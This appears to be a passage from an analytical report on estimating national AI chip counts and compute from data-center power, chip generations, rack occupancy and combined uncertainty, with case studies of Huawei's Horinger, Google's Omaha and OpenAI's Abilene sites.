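For the United States, total data-center electricity use is as uncertain as the AI share. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reports that Gartner expects American data centers to use about 204 TWh in 2026, a third of it at AI data centers. The growth rates in Smith and colleagues' forecast imply about 302 TWh for the same year. A third of that would be 101 TWh instead of 68, which would raise the estimated number of chips by almost half.

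The share also goes out of date quickly. By Gartner's figures, an analyst who applied the 2025 share to 2026 electricity data would miss about a third of the AI chips.

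## How chip generation changes the count and the compute

The number of AI chips that a given amount of power can run depends on the chips' generation. Older chips draw less power each, so a megawatt runs more of them. They also do less work per watt, so the same megawatt provides less computing. An analyst who assumes the chips are newer than they are will usually underestimate the number of chips and overestimate the compute.

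### Power and throughput by chip

The table compares chips by 8-bit throughput, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS). The H100 and Nvidia's later chips support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic (FP8). The A100, first shipped in 2020, doesn't, so its figure is for 8-bit integer arithmetic (INT8).

| Chip | Power per chip | 8-bit throughput (TOPS) | TOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 400 W | 624 (INT8) | 1.6 |
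| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 1,979 | 2.8 |
| Nvidia B200, in a GB200 rack | 1,200 W | 4,950 | 4.1 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1,200 to 1,400 W | 5,000 | 3.6 to 4.2 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | About 1,800 W | 17,500 | 9.7 |
| Google TPUv7 | About 950 W (inferred) | 4,614 | 4.9 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Not published | About 1,300 | Unknown |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Not published | 2,520 | Unknown |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 400 W | 560 to 800 (INT8) | 1.4 to 2.0 |
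| Huawei Ascend 910C | 700 W | 1,500 to 1,600 (INT8) | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR, on a card | Under 600 W | 804 | At least 1.3 |

*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the TDPs of the A100, H100 and older Ascend chips, and gives 1.2 kW for the B300. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts Rubin at roughly 1.8 kW, 0.4 kW more than the B300, which implies 1.4 kW for the B300. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a less reliable source, lists a second Rubin power mode of about 2.3 kW. In that mode, Rubin would do 7.6 TOPS per watt.

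Nvidia normally advertises a "sparse" throughput figure, which applies only when the chip can skip many zeros in a calculation. Epoch AI halves it to get the "dense" figure used here. Tom's Hardware gives Rubin 1.6 times the 8-bit throughput of the B300, probably because it compared a dense Rubin figure with a sparse B300 one. The ratio is 3.5 when both figures are dense.

The Ascend 910C has no published 8-bit specification, so Epoch AI assumes twice the 16-bit rate. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* supports the 16-bit figure. It gives 300,000 trillion operations per second for a system of 384 chips, or about 780 trillion per chip.

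Introl's *AI Accelerators Beyond GPUs* gives the throughput of the TPUv7 and Trainium3 but not their power. The 950-watt figure for the TPUv7 is inferred from Epoch AI's estimate for a Google building in Omaha, assuming that the building holds only TPUv7s and has the same overheads as the GB200 rack.

A newer chip isn't always more efficient by this measure. The B300 has about 100 GB more memory than the B200 but does the same amount of 8-bit work per watt, or slightly less. On paper, Huawei's Ascend 950PR does about half as much 8-bit work as the 910C, although the 950PR supports FP8 and the 910C's figure is for whole-number arithmetic.

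### What 100 MW can run

With server and IT overheads, an H100 accounts for about 1.45 kW of IT power and a B200 for 2.09 kW. A data center with 100 MW of IT power, all of it for AI, can therefore run about 69,000 H100s or 48,000 B200s at full load. Each B200 in a GB200 rack has 2.5 times the throughput of an H100, so 48,000 B200s provide about 120,000 H100-equivalents. The operator therefore gets 74% more compute from 30% fewer chips by using B200s. The chip alone does only 46% more work per watt, and the rest of the gain comes from the rack's lower overhead.

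The method in ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives chip counts within about 10% of those above. It assumes 145 kW for a GB200 rack and reserves some power for ordinary servers and storage. Scaled to 100 MW of IT power, it gives about 43,000 B200s or 65,500 H200s. The H200 has nearly the same throughput and server power as the H100.

The estimates agree less well for Huawei. ChinaTalk gives about 600 kW for the CloudMatrix system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, or 1.56 kW per chip. This is 2.2 times the chip's own TDP, compared with the factor of 1.74 that Epoch AI takes from Nvidia's rack. ChinaTalk's method would put 55,000 of these chips in 100 MW, equivalent to about 43,000 H100s, while the Nvidia factor would put 82,000 there, equivalent to about 64,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents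 at 170 MW, or 48,000 per 100 MW, which falls between the two.

Nvidia lists 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW per chip for everything at the site. At 1.8 kW per chip plus the usual overheads, 100 MW of IT power would run only 32,000 chips, so Nvidia probably assumes a power limit below 1.8 kW. It gives the site's 8-bit throughput as exactly 40,000 times one chip's full rating, or 354,000 H100-equivalents. That figure is too high if the lower limit slows the chips down.

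H100-equivalents compare peak speeds, which chips rarely reach. ChinaTalk estimates training performance by assuming that chips do 200 operations for each byte they read from memory, which leaves them waiting for data part of the time. By this estimate, a site full of GB200 racks does only 9% more work than an H200 site with the same power, although its peak throughput is about 64% higher. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in which the Ascend 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance, below the 76 to 81% that the table implies. Newer hardware does better on other measures. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit throughput.

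### A fleet of three generations

A country that has bought chips for several years will have a mixture of generations. The next table divides 100 MW of IT power among A100s, H100s and B200s, assuming that A100 servers have the same overheads as H100 servers.

| Share of power: A100 / H100 / B200 | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 120,000 | 38,000 |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 85,000 | 67,000 |
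| 33 / 33 / 33 | 79,000 | 75,000 |
| 10 / 30 / 60 | 61,000 | 96,000 |
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 48,000 | 120,000 |

Without information about the mixture, the count varies by a factor of 2.5 and the compute by a factor of 3.2. The three mixed fleets differ by only about 40% on either measure, so even rough knowledge of the mixture narrows the estimates a lot. The top row could also overstate the compute. An A100 can't train in FP8, and at its 16-bit speed it does only 16% of the work of an H100 using FP8, so the 120,000 A100s would match 19,000 H100s training in FP8.

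World sales suggest a reasonable default. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, whose chips alone would draw over 10 GW, or roughly 0.67 kW per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 100 MW would support about 86,000 H100-equivalents after overheads, which is between the figures for the last two mixed fleets. A country with restricted access to new chips should have fewer H100-equivalents per megawatt than this average.

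### Inferring the chips from the owner and the date

When a site's chip model is unknown, Epoch AI infers it from the owner's purchases and the site's opening date. For a Google site running in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7 chips.

The ownership estimates start from manufacturers' sales. Nvidia has repeatedly said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI divides those sales among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. It assigns TPUs to Google, Trainium chips to Amazon, and all Ascend chips to Chinese customers as a group.

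A data center's opening date is a better guide to its chip generation if it uses TPUs than if it uses Nvidia chips. Google switches production quickly from one TPU to the next, although it makes a cheaper line and a training line in parallel. Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, brought in about a third of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter ending January 2025 and nearly 70% of its data-center computing revenue in the next quarter. Sales of the older H100 and H200 then rose again.

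This overlap affects Epoch AI's example of a Microsoft site that was running by the second quarter of 2025, which Epoch assumes used B200s. With a one-quarter lag, the chips would date from early 2025, when Nvidia was still selling many H100s and H200s. If half of such a site's power went to H100s and half to B200s, 100 MW would run 58,000 chips, equivalent to 94,000 H100s. Assuming only B200s would undercount the chips by 18% and overstate the compute by 27%.

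### Where the inference fails

Guessing the kind of chip from a data center's owner may give the wrong answer. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, but Epoch AI estimates that each accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025. A Google building could therefore contain Google's chips, Nvidia's, or both.

The ownership figures can also be wrong. Amazon disclosed in February 2026 that it had over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, so the earlier best estimate of 2.5 million was too high by a factor of about 1.8. The reasoning could also be circular, because Epoch AI bases its ownership figures for xAI, and some of those for Amazon, on its own estimates for their data centers. To avoid this, Epoch AI uses only the independent part of the ownership data when it infers a site's chips.

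A refit makes a data center's opening date a misleading guide to which chips it holds. If an operator replaced A100s with B200s on the same 100 MW, the number of chips would fall by 60% and the compute would roughly triple, while the building and the grid connection could stay the same. New cooling equipment outside might reveal a switch to GB200 racks, but not necessarily a switch to air-cooled B200 servers. Estimates based on manufacturers' sales also miss where chips go when their first owner resells them.

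China is the hardest case. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips there in 2024, mostly versions with reduced performance, and they think tens of thousands of its better chips were probably smuggled in. Epoch AI doesn't explicitly model smuggled chips. The H20, a reduced version that Nvidia sold in China from February 2024 to April 2025, has about 15% of the H100's 8-bit throughput, based on a rating from the research firm Bernstein. An analyst who knew only that a Chinese site used chips of the H100's generation could be wrong about its compute by a factor of almost seven.

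When a chip's power draw is unpublished, the analyst's count can be wrong even after the chip model has been identified. If a Trainium2 draws 20% less power than the analyst assumes, the site can run 25% more of them than estimated.

### How long chips stay in service

An analyst who adds up past sales must also decide when to remove old chips from the total. Smith and colleagues assume an average lifetime of five years for AI servers, with a range of 4 to 5.5 years across their scenarios. The 2024 edition assumed that AI servers last as long as ordinary ones, whose lifetime reached 5.7 years in 2023.

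The evidence on actual chip lifetimes conflicts. Smith and colleagues cite statements from industry experts in 2024 and 2025 about high early failure rates and lifetimes of one to three years in some deployments, but also 2025 reports of AI servers that have run for more than five years. ChinaTalk uses three years in its cost comparison but notes that chips can last much longer, and that three years may only be when an upgrade pays off. Epoch AI considers three to six years likely for Nvidia's chips.

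These reports may describe different situations. An operator with spare power has little reason to switch off a working A100, since the chip is already paid for. An operator that can't get more power could get much more compute from the same supply with newer chips, so it may replace the A100 early. Average chip lifetimes could therefore differ between countries, with older chips staying in use longer where electricity is plentiful and new chips are scarce.

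In Smith and colleagues' model, cutting the lifetime from five years to four reduces the number of American AI servers in 2030 from nearly 19 million to 16 million. The effect on compute should be smaller, because the retired chips are the slowest. Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its sales totals because sales have grown so fast that old chips are a small part of the stock.

Retiring old chips reduces a country's chip count more than its compute, because newer chips are more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth held for five years and compute per chip rose by 50% a year, chips in their fifth year would make up about 6% of the total number but less than 2% of the compute. Retiring all chips after three years instead of five would reduce the count by 15% and the compute by 5%. The losses would be larger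 in a country that had stopped receiving new chips, since more of its stock would be old.

### Compute per megawatt in Omaha

Google's Omaha data center shows how far compute and power can diverge at one site. Epoch AI estimates that each of its five completed or planned buildings has 79 MW of IT power.

| Building | Opening date | H100-equivalents added | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
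| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 5,100 |

The three completed buildings have 199,000 H100-equivalents at 237 MW. Epoch AI projects 904,000 at 395 MW by mid-2028, which would be 4.5 times the compute with two-thirds more power.

The projection depends on chips that Google has not yet installed and implies that compute per megawatt will rise 3.6-fold in the two years after Building 3 opened. The historical trend in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) is much slower, and would give only a doubling and a site total of about 610,000. That trend is for 16-bit arithmetic and predates the newest chips, but even Nvidia's Rubin does only about 2.4 times as much 8-bit work per watt as the B200, which Nvidia began shipping in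 late 2024. The projected 904,000 therefore looks high unless Google's next chips improve faster than Nvidia's have.

The compute in the existing buildings is also uncertain. Their cooling towers and generators indicate power, but the compute depends largely on when each building opened. If Google refitted the first two buildings with the chips assumed for Building 3, the site would have 333,000 H100-equivalents instead of 199,000 at the same 237 MW.

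Chip count and compute can also grow at different rates from one quarter to the next. According to Epoch AI, the chip company Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined compute of the chips shipped doubled. An analyst who assumed that shipments grew as fast as compute would overstate the growth in shipments.

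### Which unit a declaration should use

Suppose a government declares 80,000 chips without naming the models. At full load, they would need 66 MW of IT power if they were A100s, 116 MW if they were H100s and 167 MW if they were B200s. A declaration of 80,000 H100-equivalents would be no easier to test, because that much compute would need 211 MW from A100s but only 67 MW from B200s.

For a declaration to be checkable against power records, it should therefore list the number of chips of each model, the type of server and any power limit the operator has set. The same list can be used to calculate the chips' total compute in H100-equivalents.

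The declaration also has to define a chip. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so the total by the usual definition was 3 million. Counting packages would avoid this confusion and match how manufacturers state TDP.

If a treaty needs a single number, the total TDP of all declared chips would be the easiest to compare with power records. But it would be a poor measure of compute, because 48 MW of TDP could be 120,000 A100s or 40,000 B200s, and the B200s would have more than twice the total throughput. Even if a country declared how many chips of each model it had, verifiers could use power records to check only the total TDP. They would need delivery records or inspections to check the split between models.

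## Buildings that are finished but not full

The formula that converts facility power into a chip count assumes full racks, but a newly finished hall may have few servers or none. Rack occupancy is the share of a data center's rack positions that hold installed equipment, and the chip count is proportional to it. A hall with 100 MW of IT power has room for about 48,000 B200s, but at 50% occupancy it holds about 24,000. Its cooling plant and substation look the same either way, so built capacity sets an upper limit on the number of installed chips but is weak evidence of the actual number.

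### Four states

A finished building can be an empty shell, a powered hall with few servers, or a full hall whose chips are lightly used. Its owner may also have chips in storage because there is no power for them.

| State | What is there | Records that help identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty shell | Walls and a roof, with little or no cooling equipment | Satellite images, construction filings |
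| Powered but unfilled hall | Cooling, generators and a grid connection, but few servers | Low meter readings, leases, delivery records |
| Installed but idle chips | Full racks with little work | Interval meter readings, the operator's inventory and job records |
| Chips in storage | Hardware that draws no power | Sales and shipping records, a visit to the warehouse |

A partly filled hall and a full but idle one are the hardest to tell apart from outside. Suppose a hall with 100 MW of IT capacity draws 20 MW on average. It could be full of servers idling at 20% of their rated power, or one-third full of servers averaging 60%. It would hold 48,000 B200s in the first case and 16,000 in the second.

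Interval readings can narrow this range. If the IT load ever reached 50 MW, the hall must be at least half full, because servers can't draw more than their rated power for long. A low peak is much weaker evidence of how full the hall is, since the operator may never have run all the chips at full load at the same time.

### Huawei's Horinger site, building by building

Huawei's data center in Horinger, south of Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, has buildings in several of these states. Epoch AI keeps a dated log of the site, and its researchers Cottier and Bye (2026) describe the estimate in more detail in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*.

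The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In August 2026, one building in the North zone had three cooling towers and several small chillers on its roof, and another had no visible cooling equipment. Nothing had changed there for at least six months. Cottier and Bye left this zone out because it was unlikely to house powerful AI chips. The building without cooling may be an empty shell.

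The West and South zones had four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, and the cooling model estimated their IT capacity at 286 MW. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the rack occupancy reported for the whole Horinger New Area, which leaves about 217 MW. One of the four buildings had shown no sign of operation, and excluding it lowers the estimate of capacity in use to 170 MW.

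Cottier and Bye estimate that this power runs 113,000 chips (105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs), or 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 1.5 kW of IT power per Ascend chip. An analyst who divided the full 286 MW by 1.5 kW would get about 190,000 chips, 68% more.

The log dates each increase from satellite images:

- Building 1 was structurally complete in February 2025. An image from June 11 showed moving fans on some of its cooling towers, and Epoch AI counted 42 MW from then on. Water vapor above the towers in March 2026 suggested that the building was still running.
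- Building 4 was also structurally complete in February 2025, apart from several cooling towers. The towers were in place by March 2026, but a crane still stood over the building and there was no visible vapor. Epoch AI counted the building from May 12, when an image showed moving fans and parked cars, bringing the site to 87 MW.
- Building 5 still needed work in front of its generator enclosure in May 2026. An image from August 18 showed a complete building with moving fans, which brought the total to 170 MW.

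An analyst who counted Building 4's chips when its structure was complete would have counted them almost 15 months too early. The dates in the log are when the images were taken, so Building 5 could have started weeks before August 18.

Replacing Epoch AI's 76% with other values shows how much the totals depend on it. The table assumes the same mix of chips at every occupancy, and some totals differ slightly because of rounding.

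| | 50% occupancy | 76% (Epoch AI) | 95% occupancy | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building 1 | 28 MW | 42 MW | 53 MW | 55 MW |
| Building 4 | 30 MW | 45 MW | 56 MW | 59 MW |
| Building 5 | 55 MW | 83 MW | 104 MW | 109 MW |
| All three | 112 MW | 170 MW | 213 MW | 224 MW |
| Chips | 74,000 | 113,000 | 141,000 | 149,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 53,000 | 81,000 | 101,000 | 107,000 |

Cottier and Bye give a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Varying occupancy from 50 to 95% produces a range a little under half as wide, so occupancy is a large source of uncertainty, but not the only one.

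The 76% occupancy figure may not apply to Huawei's buildings, because it is an average for the whole district. 内蒙古新闻网's *算力规模全国第一后* (2026) reports 62 computing centers there, including those of banks and the three state telecom companies. Huawei makes its own accelerators and could supply its own racks first, which would raise its occupancy above the average. But a building whose fans have only just started could be much emptier. If Building 5 was 20% full in August, the site had about 109 MW in use and 52,000 H100-equivalents.

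The same adjustment applies to announced capacity. Building 6, still under construction, can reportedly support 100,000 accelerators. Epoch AI counts 76% of them in its projection for February 2028.

### Empty racks and idle chips in China

Chinese officials publish rack occupancy for the whole country. At the end of June 2026 it was 71.4%, according to an industry ministry official quoted in IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). The figure covers ordinary data centers as well as AI ones.

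Some clusters in western China have been much emptier. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a Beijing industry association that found 34 to 41% of racks in use in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters. The association also reported that many western data centers mainly stored data, so even an occupied rack there may have no AI chips. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) describes a new hall in western China, built for 100,000 domestic chips, with less than 20% of its racks filled.

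Other statistics measure how much the installed chips are used. 赛格大道 reports figures from a government research institute showing that the supply of AI computing in 2025 was about 3.8 billion card-hours (one card-hour is one accelerator available for an hour). Customers used 1.4 billion of them, or 36.8%. The unused card-hours come from installed chips, so they are not evidence of empty racks. The article nevertheless combines them with the examples of empty racks to conclude that more than half of China's roughly 500 AI computing centers are vacant.

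Data center "utilization" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A Beijing city government glossary (*名词解释*) defines it as the number of racks in use divided by the total number of racks. In most English sources, it means how heavily the servers are used. According to an opinion article by 郭 (2026), *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, clusters of at least 10,000 chips generally have more than 70% of their racks filled, but their servers run at only 25 to 40% utilization.

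If an analyst mistook the 36.8% for rack occupancy and applied it to Horinger, the estimate would fall from 81,000 H100-equivalents to about 39,000. The omitted chips would still be in the building, and a declaration of installed chips would have to include them.

The card-hour figures can't cover all of China's chips either. A chip available all year supplies 8,760 card-hours, so 3.8 billion card-hours would come from about 434,000 chips. Huawei alone made about 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia legally delivered about a million to China the year before. The statistic is probably mostly for computing that operators offer to outside customers, and large companies' own chips may be much busier. Alibaba's chief executive said almost none of the cards in its cloud servers were idle. 郭 reports that centers with Nvidia or Ascend chips run near full load, while most of those with lesser-known brands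 stand idle. Huawei's Horinger site therefore probably has fewer idle chips than the national figures suggest.

#### What the national rack count allows

China had 15.56 million standard racks in service in June 2026, according to 央视新闻's *1556万架标准机架、智能算力规模全球第二 一批算力项目迎来新进展* (2026). Chinese statistics usually count 2.5 kW as one standard rack, which would make the total about 39 GW of IT capacity. At 71.4% occupancy, 11 GW would be empty. That would be enough power for more than 7 million Ascend 910Cs at Horinger's 1.5 kW per chip. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold about 0.9 million of them by the end of March 2026.

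Most of those empty positions are probably unsuitable for dense AI servers, so the usable space is much smaller. A ceiling calculated from China's total rack capacity would still be too loose to test a declared chip count.

The occupied racks would have about 28 GW of capacity. Metered consumption by China's internet data services averaged 13.3 GW in October, including cooling. Either the equipment in occupied racks draws less than half its allotted power, or the electricity category leaves out many data centers. Both are likely to some extent.

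#### Why operators build before they can fill

赛格大道 attributes much of the empty space to local governments' targets, which reward investment, rack counts and nominal computing capacity. Companies care about paid card-hours and the cost of running a model. A local government can therefore meet its targets with a hall that has no customers. Zhongwei has started to change this and, Hanso reports, now pays builders only after they have found clients and installed equipment.

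Some finished buildings may also not be full because their operators have customers but can't get enough chips. 赛格大道 puts a year's domestic production capacity at about 2.6 million AI chips and demand at more than 4.2 million.

Under either explanation, a finished hall is weaker evidence of chips in China than at a large American cloud company. Without site data, an analyst can reasonably start from the national average of 71.4% for an established Chinese data center, but should allow for values as low as 20% for a new one in western China.

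China also plans to make idle chips easier to rent through a national computing network. 郭 reports that the network already connects 578 pools of computing resources across 31 provinces, but different makers' chips still work together poorly. Trade has been modest so far. Horinger's platform, one of the first to join, had handled 126 million yuan (less than $20 million) in transactions since January 2025, according to 新华社's *呼和浩特绿色算力产业发展观察* (2026). By comparison, Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Huawei's site alone at $6.4 billion.

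If the market grows, idle chips in China will get more work and draw more power, and an analyst could mistake the increase for new hardware.

The government may soon have better evidence. IT之家 reports that a live database shows the operating status of computing centers with 70% of the country's computing resources. Outsiders can't check a declaration against the database unless the government gives them access.

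### American chips waiting for power

In the United States, Microsoft in late 2025 and Amazon in 2026 had the opposite problem. They had chips in storage because they lacked buildings or power for them.

In this situation, power evidence undercounts the chips a company owns. At Epoch AI's assumed cost for servers and networks, the $5 billion of Nvidia racks that Amazon expected in August 2026 would be about 190 MW of equipment, or roughly 92,000 B200s. Any of those racks put into storage would not show up in the company's meter readings.

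An analyst who sees a finished hall with its cooling plant installed might count its chips as running when the hall has no grid power and the chips are in a warehouse elsewhere. The estimate would be too high for running chips but could be about right for chips owned. Meter readings would correct the count of running chips, but to test a declaration that covers every chip in the country, the analyst would still have to add an allowance for chips in storage.

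### The fit-out lag

Even where power is plentiful, some chips are always waiting while workers install racks, connect cooling and networks, and test everything. Cottier and Bye allow four months between sale and deployment at Horinger, a month more than Epoch AI's usual lag. Building 2 at Horinger had its completion filing around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI adds three months for installing servers, so it expects the building to begin operating in late December.

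This delay matters more when sales are growing quickly, because recent purchases make up more of the total. If annual sales grow by a factor of *g* and the lag is *L* years, the share of all chips sold that is not yet running is roughly:

share waiting = 1 − g^(−L)

Epoch AI puts growth in the compute sold at about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, 20% of all the compute ever sold would not yet be running if the lag were three months, and 26% if it were four. The share of chips not yet running would be smaller, because newer chips are faster. If compute per chip grows by 50% a year, as in the earlier example, that share would be 12 to 16%. A power shortage that stretched the lag to six months would raise the share of chips to 23%.

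Construction times vary too much for analysts to assume one standard lag. Epoch AI found that Horinger's earlier buildings took about two years on average from the start of the shell to nearly full operation. Alibaba says that in nearby Ulanqab it has cut the time to build a large data center to 100 days, down from between 6 and 12 months. 新华每日电讯's *世界算力竞逐，内蒙古何以崛起？* (2026) gives four and a half months as the fastest time from foundations to delivery for an Alibaba building there. But 郭 calls nine months the national record for a prefabricated center. The shorter times may cover single buildings or leave out some of the work. At Alibaba's claimed speed, an analyst who bought images every six months could miss the whole construction period.

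Ulanqab also has buildings at different stages. 新华每日电讯 found that one operator had 10 of its 12 planned buildings in use, while another was still lifting equipment into two newly topped-out halls. Contracts run further ahead than construction. 科技日报's *内蒙古乌兰察布* (2026) reports that companies have signed for more than 7 million racks in the city, or 17.5 GW if these are standard racks.

Electricity use suggests that little of this capacity is running. 内蒙古新闻网 reports that the computing industry used 4.8 TWh in the first half of 2026 on the western Inner Mongolia grid, which serves Ulanqab and Horinger. That is an average of 1.1 GW, or about one-sixteenth of the capacity signed for in Ulanqab alone. Consumption was 79% higher than a year earlier, a rise of almost 500 MW, so operators were starting up new equipment.

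Later images can show whether more of a single building's cooling towers have started, which would suggest that the operator is filling more racks. A meter would be more precise. Suppose the three operating buildings at Horinger together reached a peak IT load of 150 MW. With 224 MW of capacity, their occupancy would have to be at least 67%, which would rule out the 50% column in the table. If the peak then stayed at 150 MW for a year while the operator reported heavy use, the remaining racks would probably be empty.

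## How tight a national estimate can be

A national chip estimate combines all the uncertainties described so far, from fan capacity to empty racks, with uncertainty about sites that nobody has found. The width of its range depends on how large each error is and whether the errors are independent. Errors partly cancel when an analyst combines sources or adds up sites, unless the sources or sites share them.

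### Six figures for one building

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings and is unusually well documented. Epoch AI found six figures for the facility power of one building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. It settled on 147 MW, below the midpoint of about 165 MW, because it gave more weight to the figures it considered most trustworthy.

Several company statements support the lower end. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Crusoe, the site's developer, disclosed 50,000 Blackwell GPUs per building. At 2,088 watts each, they would need 104 MW of IT power, or 146 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. Crusoe had also reported about 103 MW of IT power per building. In September 2026, Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes that this is exactly six times 103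 MW.

These three figures are not independent. Crusoe supplied both the chip count and the IT power, and Oracle probably took its number from the same design. If Crusoe built or filled the halls differently from the design, all three could be wrong by the same amount.

The substations give a more independent check. One supplies 200 MW and the other 1 GW, which comes to 150 MW per building if neither has spare capacity. Epoch AI describes the 200 MW substation as enough for the first two buildings, but they would need 294 MW at full load, or 147 MW each. Either the site's gas turbines supplied the rest or the buildings ran well below capacity.

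The sources also contain less information about dates than about capacity. Oracle had given no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI counts them as operational from November 1, 2026, because Building 3 took about seven months to go from a similar stage of construction to operation. The two buildings hold a quarter of the site's capacity, so a wrong date would change the estimate of the site's current chip count more than the choice between 147 and 165 MW would.

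### When another source narrows the range

Suppose an analyst has six estimates of a building's power, each with an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors are independent, the average of the six has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.15, because high and low errors partly cancel. The spread shrinks with the square root of the number of estimates.

If the estimates share part of their error, the gain is smaller:

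variance of the average = variance of one estimate × (shared part + (1 − shared part) / number of estimates)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If the estimates share half of their variance, averaging six of them narrows the factor only from 1.4 to 1.29, and averaging even a thousand could not bring it below 1.27.

An error shared by all the estimates moves them in the same direction, so comparing them won't reveal it. At Google's Omaha site, estimates from a count of cooling fans and from a permitted water flow agreed within 1%, but both probably covered two buildings instead of one. Close agreement is therefore good evidence only when the analyst knows where each figure came from.

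Two estimates can also share an error because they rely on the same assumption. If an analyst converts both a chip count and a cooling estimate to facility power with a peak PUE of 1.4, and the true value is 1.25, both results will be 12% too high. Epoch AI also tuned its cooling model using reference sites, and some of the reference values were based on chip counts. If Abilene was one of those sites, the model's agreement with the disclosed chip count would be weaker evidence.

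### Combining the errors for one site

A site's chip count is a product of several uncertain factors:

chips = IT power × AI share × rack occupancy / IT power per chip

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition:

log(chips) = log(IT power) + log(AI share) + log(occupancy) − log(IT power per chip)

If the errors are independent, the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances. Errors in these factors are easier to describe as ratios than as fixed amounts, since a cooling model is more likely to be wrong at every site by 40% than by 40 MW. Epoch AI makes a similar choice for chip prices. Its *Changelog* describes a switch to log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, and notes that this had only a minor effect on the estimates.

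The example below uses Epoch AI's 80% range for IT power, which is a factor of 1.4. The best estimates and the other three ranges are assumptions.

| Factor | Best estimate | 80% range | Factor either way | Variance of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 100 MW | 71 to 140 MW | 1.4 | 0.069 |
| AI share | 70% | 54 to 91% | 1.3 | 0.042 |
| IT power per chip | 2.09 kW | 1.67 to 2.61 kW | 1.25 | 0.030 |
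| Rack occupancy | 76% | 63 to 91% | 1.2 | 0.020 |
| Total | 25,000 chips | 15,000 to 43,000 | 1.67 | 0.161 |

To get each variance, the analyst takes the natural logarithm of the factor, divides it by 1.28 and squares the result. The divisor is 1.28 because 80% of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its center. For IT power, the logarithm of 1.4 is 0.336, which gives a standard deviation of 0.263 and a variance of 0.069.

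The four variances add up to 0.161, so the standard deviation is 0.40. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations in each direction, or 0.66, which converts back to a factor of about 1.9. The best estimate for the site is therefore 25,000 chips, with a 90% range of 13,000 to 49,000.

IT power is the most uncertain of the four factors and accounts for 43% of the total variance. Learning it exactly would narrow the range only from 1.9 to 1.65, because the other three factors together contribute more.

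A symmetrical range doesn't suit a site that is almost certainly full or entirely devoted to AI, because occupancy and AI share can't exceed 100%. The errors in these two estimates may also be correlated. For example, a hall that is emptier than expected may also have a lower AI share than expected. A correlation of 0.5 would widen the 90% range from a factor of 1.9 to about 2.05.

### A hundred sites

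A country with a hundred such sites would have about 2.5 million chips. If all the errors were independent from site to site, they would mostly cancel out in the total, and the 90% range would be about 7% either way.

Most of the errors are correlated across sites, because an analyst who lacks evidence about individual sites usually applies the same AI share, occupancy and power per chip to all of them. If the true average occupancy is 60% instead of 76%, the national estimate will be too high no matter how many sites it covers. Only the error in IT power averages out, because the analyst measures each site's IT power from its own cooling equipment or permits.

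| Equal sites | 90% range, factor either way |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.68 |
| 100 | 1.65 |
| Unlimited | 1.65 |

With a hundred sites, the range is 1.5 to 4.2 million chips. Most of the improvement comes from the first ten sites. After that, a better value for average occupancy or AI share helps more than another satellite image.

Real sites differ greatly in size, so their errors average out slightly less than those of equal sites would. By Epoch AI's figures, the five largest of the 99 sites in its database have 28% of the total IT power. Errors across these 99 sites would average out no better than errors across about 45 equal sites, which would still leave the factor at about 1.65.

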